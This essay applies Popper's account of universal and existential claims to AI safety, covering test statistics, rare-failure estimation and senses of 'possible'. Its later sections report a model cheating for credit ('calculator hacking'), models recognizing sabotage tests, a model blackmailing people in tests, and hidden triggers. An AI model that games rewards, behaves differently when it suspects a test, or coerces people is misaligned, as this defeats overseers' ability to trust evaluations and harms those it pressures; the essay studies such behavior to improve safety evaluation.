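# Testing claims that an AI system is safe and claims that it could fail

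## Universal and existential statements

In the philosophy of science, a universal claim is about every case of some kind, such as "all swans are white". An existential claim is that at least one case of some kind exists, such as "there is a black swan". A single black swan refutes the first claim and proves the second, while no number of white swans can prove the first or refute the second. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who called such claims universal and existential "statements", built his account of science on this difference. It also matters in disputes about artificial intelligence, where the claim that a system is safe is usually universal and the claim that it could fail is closer to existential.

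The difference comes from the fact that the negation of a universal claim is always an existential claim, and the other way round. To deny that all swans are white is to hold that at least one swan is not white. To deny that there is a black swan is to hold that no swan is black. In logical notation:

¬∀x (Sx → Wx) is equivalent to ∃x (Sx ∧ ¬Wx)

Here Sx means "x is a swan" and Wx means "x is white". The sign ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is at least one x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "it is not the case that".

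If a birdwatcher finds one black swan, it follows deductively that the claim "all swans are white" is false. However many white swans people see, they cannot deduce that the claim is true, because the next swan may be black. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made this point about general laws in the eighteenth century, and Popper fully accepted it.

A claim is falsifiable if people could make an observation that would contradict it, and verifiable if they could make one that would show it to be true. Nobody has to actually make the observation, and a falsifiable claim may be true. For example, "It will rain here tomorrow" is falsifiable even if it does rain, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not, because no weather could contradict it.

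### Where Popper drew the line around science

Popper developed these ideas in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, partly in opposition to the Vienna Circle, a group of thinkers who wanted to separate science from metaphysics. They had proposed that a claim is meaningful only if it can, in principle, be verified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this rule was wrong because it counted "unicorns exist" as scientific, although nobody could ever show it to be false, and dismissed "all swans are white" as meaningless, although the laws of science have the same form. He proposed instead that a theory belongs to empirical science if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it.

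Popper used the term "basic statements" for the observation reports that contradict universal statements. A basic statement has the form "there is a so-and-so at such a place and time", and it must describe an event that other suitably placed observers could check. An example is "There is a black swan on this river now."

A place and an actual bird are required because nothing observable follows from "all swans are white" alone. The claim implies only that if there is a swan at this spot, it is white, and an empty field satisfies that conditional as well as a white swan does. "All swans are white" and "all swans are black" are even compatible, since both would be true in a world without swans. Observations that agree with a universal claim are therefore very easy to find (most places have no swans), and Popper did not count them in its favor. He counted only serious attempts to refute the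 claim that had failed. He called a claim with such a record corroborated.

Corroboration does not prove a claim, and Popper denied that it makes the claim even probably true. This is one of the most contested parts of his philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration concerns only past performance. Infinitely many untested rivals also fit everything observed so far, and Popper gave no reason to expect better predictions from the corroborated claim than from one of them. The objection seems strongest when people have to rely on a claim rather than decide which one to test next.

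### Universal claims that a checker could finish checking

Some universal claims can be proved. Popper distinguished two kinds of universal claim, both of which a logician would write as "for every x, if x is of this kind, then x has this property". His example of a numerically universal claim is that no human being now living on the earth is taller than, say, eight feet. This claim covers a finite number of people, so it amounts to a long list of single claims joined by "and": this person is not taller than eight feet, nor is that one, and so on. Someone with enough time could measure everybody and so verify or refute the claim. His example of a strictly universal claim is a law of physics: the energy of a harmonic oscillator (something that vibrates about a point of rest in the simplest regular way) never falls below hν/2, where h is Planck's constant and ν is the frequency. The law applies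 to any place and any time, so no finite list of measurements could replace it.

The checker has to know that the list of cases is complete. "These are all the swans in the park" is itself a universal claim, but a numerical one about a small area, so anyone can test it by walking round the park. No one can check all swans everywhere, past and future, in this way. A claim about every living person is verifiable in principle, but in practice it is about as hard to prove as a law of nature. A numerical claim is easy to check when it covers few cases and all of them are within reach.

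Popper admitted that no argument could settle whether the laws of nature are strictly or only numerically universal. If time and the number of oscillators were both finite, a law about oscillators would amount to a very long list of statements about individual oscillators. He treated laws as strictly universal because he found it useful, and he openly called this a convention.

### Laws as prohibitions

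A universal claim is the denial of an existential one, so any law of nature can be restated as a claim that something does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the pattern: "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X". The law of conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine", meaning a machine that does work forever without a supply of energy. Popper compared laws in this form to prohibitions. One working perpetual motion machine, at a stated place where others could inspect it, would break the prohibition and refute the law.

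On this view, a law's content is what it rules out, so a law with more content can fail in more ways. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) compared two theories about light from atoms in a magnetic field. A physicist can use one to calculate exactly how far the field will split the lines in the atoms' spectrum. The other implies only that the field has some influence on the light. Almost any measurement that differed from the calculated value would refute the exact theory, while nearly every measurement would be consistent with the vague one. Popper concluded that falsifiability comes in degrees, and that a theory at greater risk of being refuted gains more support when it passes a test.

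### Isolated existential claims

The denial of the energy law is an existential claim: "there exists a perpetual motion machine". In the same collection, Popper put it beside "there exists a sea-serpent". Neither claim mentions a place or a time, so neither can be falsified without searching all of space and time, which nobody can do. If a search of some oceans finds no serpent, there may still be one in another ocean, or one that lived and died long ago. By contrast, "There is a sea-serpent now on view in the British Museum" is easy to test, because a visitor can go and look. Restricting an existential claim to one building on one day makes it falsifiable, just as restricting a universal claim to one park makes it verifiable.

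Popper accepted an odd consequence of this. "There is no perpetual motion machine" is part of empirical science and "there is a perpetual motion machine" is not, although each is the negation of the other. He pointed out that the logic is symmetrical, since observation can decide each kind of claim in only one direction. The asymmetry arises because scientists test their theories against reports of particular events, which can refute universal claims but not existential ones.

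Some critics found it perverse to keep purely existential claims out of science when a single discovery could prove them. Popper replied with the invented claim that there exists a finite sequence of Latin couplets which, if pronounced in the right manner at a certain time and place, makes the Devil appear, with two small horns and one cloven hoof. A successful performance would verify this claim, but no failure could refute it, since the performer may have chosen the wrong couplets or the wrong hour. Some of Popper's positivist friends told him that the claim was empirical and false. Popper also thought it false, but not because of any observation, and he asked them what observation had shown it to be false.

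Popper also argued from probability. In an infinite universe, he reasoned, a purely existential claim is almost certain to be true as a matter of logic, and no observation can lower its probability. So anyone who treats the claim about the spell as empirical and judges it by probability has every reason to believe it. Popper could have widened his definition of science to include verifiable claims as well as falsifiable ones, but he decided against it so that he could reject the spell on other grounds. The example shows that being provable in principle does little to recommend a claim. But it is an extreme case, because nobody has any reason to expect the spell to work, whereas there are reasons to believe many other existential claims.

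An existential claim can be supported by a larger theory it belongs to, which is why Popper wrote of "isolated" existential claims. Chemists could infer from the periodic table that an element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium, existed. Taken alone, that claim was as irrefutable as the claim that a sea-serpent exists, because a chemist who failed to find the element could always look in another rock. According to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Researchers then knew what to look for, and finding an element 72 without those properties would have been evidence against Bohr's theory.

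The discovery of Neptune followed the same pattern. No night's observation could refute the claim that there is an undiscovered planet. But the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier combined that claim with Newton's mechanics and the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and calculated where the planet had to be. Johann Galle found it there in 1846, at the Berlin observatory. The existential claim became testable once the theory added a location. In other cases, such as forecasts, a date makes the claim testable.

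### What "unfalsifiable" does not mean

When Popper called a claim unfalsifiable, he meant that it lay outside empirical science, not that it was false. He called many such claims "metaphysical", which sounds more dismissive than he intended. For example, the claim that a sea-serpent exists is unfalsifiable, but it may be true, and somebody may prove it by catching one.

Popper also did not think that a claim was meaningless just because it couldn't be tested. Everyone agrees that "there is no perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, since it is a law of physics. But nobody can understand the denial of a claim without understanding the claim itself, so "there is a perpetual motion machine" must be meaningful too, whether or not it can be tested. Popper complained that readers kept mistaking falsifiability for a test of meaning, when he had proposed it only as a way to separate science from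 everything else.

An unfalsifiable theory can also become falsifiable later. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun at first yielded no predictions that could be falsified, and astronomers later worked out how to test it. Popper cited atomism as another speculation that became important to science. In one essay he wrote that untestable theories are of no interest to empirical scientists, but on the same page he wrote that most scientific theories originate in myths. Perhaps the fairest reading is that experimenters cannot work on a claim until it becomes testable.

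### Duhem's point about refutation

So far a single black swan has been enough to refute a universal claim. In practice it often is not, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) set out before Popper wrote. Nobody tests a hypothesis entirely alone. To get a prediction out of it, a scientist has to add assumptions about the conditions of the test, the instruments and usually other theories. If T is the hypothesis, A the added assumptions and p the prediction, the reasoning runs:

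(T ∧ A) → p; but ¬p; therefore ¬(T ∧ A)

The conclusion is that T and A are not both true, which does not show that T is false. In the swan example, T is "all swans are white" and A includes "this bird is a swan" and "this is its natural colour". Someone shown a black bird may reply that it belongs to another species, or that it is covered in soot.

When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory, they kept the theory and questioned their assumption that they knew all the planets. This led to the discovery of Neptune. Mercury's orbit did not match their calculations either, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the orbit. Astronomers could not have known from the mismatch alone whether the theory or another assumption was wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher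 Imre Lakatos argued that astronomers would not have abandoned Newton's theory if Galle had looked for Neptune and seen nothing. They could have blamed the earth's atmosphere or supposed that an asteroid belt was hiding the planet.

Popper conceded much of this and answered with rules for how scientists should behave. A new assumption may rescue a theory only if it leads to new predictions that could fail, as the unseen planet did, rather than merely removing the conflict. Declaring that no black bird counts as a swan breaks this rule, because it turns "all swans are white" into a definition, which no bird could contradict. Popper also held that a stray report should not overturn a well-tested theory, and asked for an effect that other people could check. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black". Even if the birds had since died, people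 could still question witnesses and read documents.

Nobody can therefore tell whether a theory is scientific from the wording of its claims alone, because that also depends on what its supporters do when a prediction fails. Some critics think this concession leaves falsifiability no better off than verifiability. That seems too strong for simple cases, with few assumptions that people can test one by one. For example, a zoologist can check that the bird is a swan, and washing it can show whether its color is natural. The difficulty grows with the number of untested assumptions. It also affects existential claims, because a black swan proves "there is a black swan" only if it really is a swan and really is black. Anyone who doubts this has grounds to reject the proof as well as the refutation of "all swans are white".

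## What it means to claim that an AI system is safe

"This AI system is safe" looks like a description of a single object, as "this car is red" does. Anyone can settle the color of the car with one look. The claim about the AI system covers everything it will do for everyone who uses it, so it has the same form as "all swans are white". Written out, a safety claim is that the system will not cause a stated kind of harm, whatever input people give it, in whatever setting they use it, at any time:

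∀i ∀s ∀t ¬H(i, s, t)

H(i, s, t) means that the system causes the stated harm when it receives input i in setting s at time t. The setting includes the tools and data the system can reach. One combination of i, s and t for which H is true refutes the claim that the system never causes this harm.

A claim that one named AI system is safe covers a finite number of uses, because people will use the system only so many times. In Popper's terms, the claim is numerically universal, like a claim about all the swans in one park. But nobody can complete the list of uses until the last user has stopped, which is too late for the answer to be useful. Before then, testers have to choose among the uses that people might make of the system, and there are far too many to try. A language model, for example, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there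 are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

Trying an input once is not enough to show that it is harmless. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. They found that this probability was small but not zero for many queries. Some queries that a model refused on most attempts occasionally produced useful instructions for something dangerous.

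Programmers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This is true of any program with too many possible inputs to try, including every language model, but not of a program with so few that a tester can try them all.

### Absolute, bounded and statistical claims

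The claim that a chatbot will never explain how to make a nerve agent is absolute. A single transcript in which it does so refutes the claim, no matter who obtained the transcript or how long it took. In Popper's sense, the claim has a lot of content because it rules out so much.

A bounded claim applies only under stated conditions. For example, a company might claim that its chatbot will not explain how to cause a particular harm to people who use it in English, on the company's website, with its filters switched on. A failure under those conditions refutes the claim. A failure in Welsh, or in a copy without the filters, does not, though it may be just as harmful. Adding conditions is legitimate as long as an observer can check them without knowing whether any harm occurred. "When people use it properly" is a bad condition if the company decides what counts as proper use after seeing what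 went wrong.

A company can also make a claim about a failure rate, such as that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer at most once in a thousand uses. Strictly speaking, no number of dangerous answers refutes this claim, because a system with that failure rate could, by very bad luck, fail ten times in a row. People therefore have to decide in advance how improbable a result must be for them to reject the claim. Suppose testers run a thousand trials. If the true rate is exactly one in a thousand, they will see at least one failure about 63% of the time, so a single failure is very weak evidence against the claim. The chance of ten or more failures at that rate is about one in ten million, and almost anyone who saw that many would reject the claim.

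Many real claims combine conditions with a rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behavior, such as deceiving a user about what the model has done, would occur in the company's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and several other kinds of use. Researchers can refute the hypothesis by finding a new misbehavior at that rate in traffic after release. But one just below the threshold would not refute it, even though it would occur almost 300 times in every 10 million responses.

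### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose testers try a system n times and see no failure. Suppose also that every trial has the same probability p of failure, and that the result of one trial does not affect another. The probability of n clean trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a long clean run is evidence against a large p. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

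(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the system would pass all n tests less than one time in twenty.

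After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that rate could mean 10,000 failures a day. The table shows how many failure-free trials it takes to lower the bound.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures the bound allows at 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 a day |
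| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every 100 days |

Testers can do everything right and still miss a failure that will occur many times in use. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 3,000 trials has about a 74% chance of missing it, yet it will occur about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. According to Jones and colleagues, test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

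Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Critical systems in civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to support a claim that a system meets this requirement, or roughly 340,000 years with a single copy. The requirement is not excessive, because even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

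In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked through a slightly stricter case, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. To tell such a system reliably from one ten times worse, they would have to wait for three failures, or about 342 years.

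Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit with a different argument. They concluded that people with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failing, should expect an even chance that it will fail within the same length of time again. To have even odds of a billion more hours without failure, they would need to have already seen a billion. Good reasons for trusting the program beforehand would reduce the hours needed, but much of the confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the test.

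Designers have tried to avoid the long test by combining several imperfect safeguards and multiplying their failure rates. If two safeguards each miss one attack in a thousand and their misses are unrelated, both miss only one attack in a million. Butler and Finelli described an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. The same probably applies to a language model and the filter in front of it, especially if the filter is another language model. A developer can find out how often both fail only by testing them together, and measuring a very low rate still requires the long test.

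Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because developers can run thousands of copies at once without waiting for real users to type. Butler and Finelli accepted that speed helps. By their figures, if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the flight requirement takes about 1.3 years instead of more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini later agreed, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that cheap computing had made far larger tests possible. They added that the doubt is then about other things, such as whether the method for checking each result is correct.

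For language models, that judge is often another language model. If it misses half of the failures, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 6/n, and if it misses nine in ten, the bound is 30/n. Running more trials with the same judge lowers the bound but doesn't correct the judge's error. If the judge never recognizes a certain kind of failure, even 30 million trials put no bound on how often it happens.

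### Estimating rates too low to observe

The rule of three counts each trial only as a pass or a fail, and researchers have recently tried to get more information from each trial. Jones and colleagues measured the elicitation probability of each query in a small test, meaning its chance of producing a bad answer, including for queries that had never produced one. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

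These forecasts are useful because a developer who expects a failure at scale can fix it before release. But a factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same source and that the straight line continues. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 against assuming such continuity in software, because digital systems fail from particular combinations of events, not from steadily increasing stress. The forecasts suggest that the trend for many language model behaviors is smooth enough to extrapolate over two or three powers of ten, but they give little reason to expect the same of a failure triggered by one exact phrase.

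*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. It studies answers that run far too long or repeat themselves, which wastes computing power. A program generates random prompts, keeps the ones that led to the longest answers, searches for similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats this with a higher threshold. Multiplying the probabilities at each stage gives the probability of the extreme behavior. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, that probability is one in 10,000, although no stage involved finding anything rarer than one in ten. The paper estimates the probabilities of severe behavior in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

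The staged method depends on near misses, such as long answers that guide the program toward very long ones. It would have much less to follow if a model behaved perfectly until it met a trigger. The probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts that the program generates, and Eshra and colleagues state that these figures are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, another paper from 2026, concerns outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which plain sampling is impractical. At 10 million uses a day, an output with a probability of 10⁻⁵ would occur about 100 times a day, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ about once in 100 days.

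### Why test results may not carry over to real use

All these estimates concern the situations that the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The prompts in AI safety tests are often unusual because testers write them to provoke failures. To get closer to real use, Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

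Among types of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But it did not beat the simple guess that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way the model cheats to get credit for its work. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real environment, such as in how tools behaved. So even a developer with a huge number of real conversations can be wrong by a factor of twenty about a behavior it already knows of.

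Deployment also includes people who look for failures, and the rule of three doesn't account for them. Suppose that one prompt in a trillion gets past a system's safeguards. Ordinary users might never type it. But if one person finds it and posts it online, thousands of people may use it the next day, and the failure rate rises although nobody has changed the system. This happens often in computer security. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes a hacking contest that year in which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, although Google employs a respected team to find such flaws first.

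Developers respond by attacking their own systems, which they call red-teaming. A red team that tries hard and finds nothing has corroborated the safety claim in Popper's sense, because it made a serious attempt to refute it. But it cannot infer a failure rate from finding nothing. As Eshra and colleagues point out, red-teamers deliberately move away from ordinary prompts toward those that cause failures, so their results no longer reflect how often failures occur. A developer needs both random sampling to estimate the failure rate and a determined search to find what an attacker would find.

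Language models pose a difficulty that aircraft software does not. A test scenario may contain signs that it is a test, and a model's output can depend on those signs, as on anything else in its input. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested four models from 2025 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage, but they also counted how often the models raised, unprompted, the possibility that they were in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned in writing before acting. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

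The lower figures for Opus are less reassuring than they look. When the researchers asked the models directly which transcripts came from tests, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use. A model can evidently recognize a test without mentioning it. The simulation was realistic enough that no model could reliably tell it from real use on ordinary coding tasks, but the sabotage scenarios were still recognizable. This may be unavoidable, since companies may not yet use models for such high-stakes work, which makes an offer of it suspicious.

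This weakens the inference from tests without failures to safe behavior in use, though it doesn't show that either model behaved better because it recognized a test. The rule of three assumes the same failure rate in both settings. If a model misbehaves only where nothing suggests a test, even a million tests without a failure set no limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model that commits sabotage only when it is very unlikely to be caught. More realistic tests might help, but more tests of the same kind would not. Williams and colleagues report that the models showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in their replayed conversations as in real traffic.

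### Redefining "safe" after a failure

When a failure occurs, the people who made the safety claim can admit that it was false, or they can keep its wording and change something else. Popper listed four ways to rescue a theory without rewording it. Its defenders can add an assumption only to remove the conflict with the evidence, change the definition of a term, question the observer's competence or honesty, or question the reasoning of whoever found the conflict.

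Suppose a company claims that its chatbot will not give instructions for making chlorine gas, and a user publishes a transcript in which it does. The company might reply that a fault had disabled its filter that day, that "instructions" excludes anything a reader could find in a library, that the user forged the transcript, or that critics have misread its promise. Any of these replies could be true, and even Popper allowed that a physicist may be right to distrust reports of occult phenomena.

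Popper held that an assumption made to rescue a theory must bring new predictions that could fail. The explanation that the filter was disabled meets this rule if the company lets outsiders try the same prompt with the filter running, because they may get the instructions again. If the company thinks the transcript is a forgery, others can try to reproduce it. Popper permitted useful changes of definition, but he required scientists to treat the altered theory as new and test it again from the beginning. He ruled out changing a word's meaning without announcing it.

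An AI company that narrows its definition of "instructions" concedes its original claim. The narrower claim needs its own evidence, and the 3,000 clean trials count toward it only if the testers were looking for what the new definition covers. Retraining the model to refuse the prompt also calls for new evidence, because it produces a different system and may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule out a new fault except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The old trials still provide some evidence if the new version closely resembles the old one, but the company can't simply add them to the new total.

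The worst redefinitions leave nothing that could count as a failure. The claim "The system is safe unless people misuse it" can be tested if the company has listed the forms of misuse in advance. If misuse means any use that leads to harm, the claim is true of every system, however dangerous.

A change of definition can also make a safety claim stronger. For example, the core of the seL4 operating system has about 8,700 lines of code, and Böhme describes how its developers wrote some 200,000 lines of mathematical proof to show, among other things, that it keeps secrets from programs that have no right to them. A few years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do its work. The proof contained no mistake, but it concerned a formal description of the system that did not cover timing. The bounded claim that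 the system as described does not leak remained true, while the stronger claim that an attacker could not read the secrets was false.

Security researchers now hold that a confidential system must also take the same time whatever the secret is, although seL4's developers could have said that "confidentiality" had never included timing. A claim of confidentiality can therefore fail in a new way. The timing requirement is also hard to state exactly, because different attacks exploit different hardware effects, and Böhme notes that the seL4 project would have to define and prove a requirement for each effect to restore its guarantee. He thinks people should assume that any sufficiently large system has undiscovered flaws, and should use each one they find to improve both the system and the method that missed it.

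## What it means to claim that a failure is possible

Böhme's assumption that every large system has undiscovered flaws is a claim about what could go wrong. Warnings about AI are often claims of the same kind, for example that a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, or that an AI system could act against the people who run it. A claim that something could go wrong is different from a report that it has or a forecast that it will.

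"A chatbot has explained how to make a nerve agent" is a report. A reader can check it against the transcript, and if it is true, nothing the company does afterward will make it false. "A chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent" is a forecast. Without a date, it is an isolated existential claim, like the claim that a sea-serpent exists. "A chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent" is a possibility claim, which is weaker than both because it commits the speaker to no event. If every chatbot refuses for the next hundred years, most people will stop believing the forecast, but the possibility claim may still be true, just as a glass that nobody ever dropped could have broken.

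Anything that has happened or will happen is possible. Logicians write this as F → ◇F, where ◇F means "F is possible". But a possible failure may never happen, and the security researcher Cormac Herley has criticized his own field for confusing what can happen with what will. F → ◇F is equivalent to ¬◇F → ¬F, which means that an impossible failure never happens. So anyone who showed that a kind of failure is impossible would establish a safety claim without running any tests.

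### Four senses of "possible"

An event is logically possible if a description of it contains no contradiction. For example, it is logically possible for an AI system in California to copy itself to a computer on the moon in a tenth of a second. Very little fails this test. One exception is an AI system that can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

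An event is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature. The copy on the moon is physically impossible because light takes about 1.3 seconds to get there. An AI-run factory that builds a complete copy of itself out of rock, without human help, is physically possible because no known law forbids it. Bacteria copy themselves all the time, but nobody knows how to build such a factory. Some philosophers of physics find this standard definition too crude. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that notions of possibility proposed by the philosopher John Norton better fit the intuitions of working physicists.

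An event is technically possible if people or machines could cause it with the means they already have. Many companies now use AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use other tools with little supervision. An agent with the password to a company's customer database could already delete every record.

Finally, an event is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out. Suppose the users of a language model don't know whether it has a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it misbehave. They are right to say that it might have one, even if it turns out to have none. Epistemic possibility therefore depends on what the speaker knows at the time, and it can disappear when the speaker learns something, even though the model hasn't changed.

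An event can be epistemically possible but not technically possible, as when people worry about an attack that, unknown to them, cannot work. It can also be technically possible when everyone believes they have ruled it out. Arguments about AI go wrong when "could" changes meaning partway through. Someone may show that a failure involves no contradiction and then speak as if existing systems could cause it. Conversely, a critic may dismiss as a "mere logical possibility" something that an agent could do with tools it already has.

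### How a law can rule out a possibility

Physicists reject plans for perpetual motion machines without examining the machines, because they would violate the law of conservation of energy. This rejection is only as secure as the law and the assumptions needed to apply it, so anyone who says that something is impossible also makes a claim that could be refuted.

The fear of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that began running in 2008, is a good example. According to some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity is far stronger at tiny distances than anyone has measured. If so, the collider might produce microscopic black holes, and some people worried that one of these might sink into the earth and swallow it. Running the collider to find out would have meant risking that outcome.

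In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) began with the usual answer, that such a black hole would evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes evaporate, and physicists have since derived the result in several other ways. But Giddings and Mangano conceded that parts of Hawking's original derivation rest on assumptions that apparently do not hold. They therefore asked what a black hole would do if the prediction were wrong and it never evaporated.

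Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the earth hard enough to produce collisions of more than 100 trillion electronvolts, against a maximum of 14 trillion at the LHC. So for billions of years, cosmic rays have been producing whatever the LHC can produce. Giddings and Mangano saw a gap in this familiar argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the earth, whereas the LHC might make one slow enough to stay. They showed that electrically charged black holes would stop inside the earth or the sun, so the survival of both is evidence that charged black holes are harmless, but neutral ones might not stop.

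The argument for neutral black holes relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. The outcome depends on the unknown distance below which gravity would behave as the speculative theories predict. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole trapped in the earth would grow too slowly to matter before the solar system ends naturally. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, cosmic rays would have produced black holes in dense stars and destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers observe such stars that are a billion years old or more. Together the two arguments cover every possible distance, and both apply between 1.5 and 20 nanometers.

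At each uncertain step, they chose the assumption least favorable to their conclusion. They assumed the fastest black hole growth in the earth and the slowest in the stars. They also assumed that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would produce fewer black holes, although the evidence increasingly pointed the other way. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

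Their argument was risky in Popper's sense, because the stars might have turned out to be young. Its result also applies to only one machine. For a proposed collider of 100 trillion electronvolts, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to redo the analysis with new production rates and further astronomical evidence.

### What could play that part for AI

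Some failures of some AI systems are impossible for equally good reasons. A chess program that can output only legal moves cannot give instructions for making chlorine gas, however it was trained. A model that has never had access to a hospital's records, and has no connection to them, cannot look them up. In these cases the system's design rules out the failure, as a physical law would, and the argument is strong if the description of the design is complete. Spectre defeated seL4's guarantee because the description omitted timing.

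Developers of general-purpose agents often rely on isolation, because an agent with no internet connection cannot attack anything on the internet. But the people who claim that a particular installation has no connection may have overlooked something. OpenAI relied on such a claim in July 2026, and it turned out to be false.

The dense stars have no obvious counterpart in AI either. They mattered because a harsher version of the experiment had already happened naturally many times. The closest thing for AI is the record of human criminals and earlier models, which have been attacking banks and power grids for years without destroying them. This is some evidence that a new model no better at such attacks would also fail to destroy them, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that is better or runs in a million copies.

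Researchers do not have a well-tested theory from which they could work out what a given training process will never produce, so they cannot rule out a broad possibility such as an agent turning against its operators. Even after one of Anthropic's own models had blackmailed people in tests, the company's researchers had to choose among several hypotheses about why. A failure that cannot be ruled out remains possible, but that does not establish how likely it is, and researchers still have to decide which possibilities deserve attention.

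### Which possibilities to count

Similarly, climate scientists cannot give reliable probabilities for everything the climate might do, so some of their advice to governments is about what might happen. In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz asked how anyone can justify such claims, including the claim that some outcome is the worst possible.

Betz distinguished two rules. Under "modal verificationism" ("modal" here means concerning possibility), scientists count an outcome as possible only when they have shown that it is, for example by producing it in a climate model they trust. Under "modal falsificationism", they count every outcome as possible until they have shown that it conflicts with what they know.

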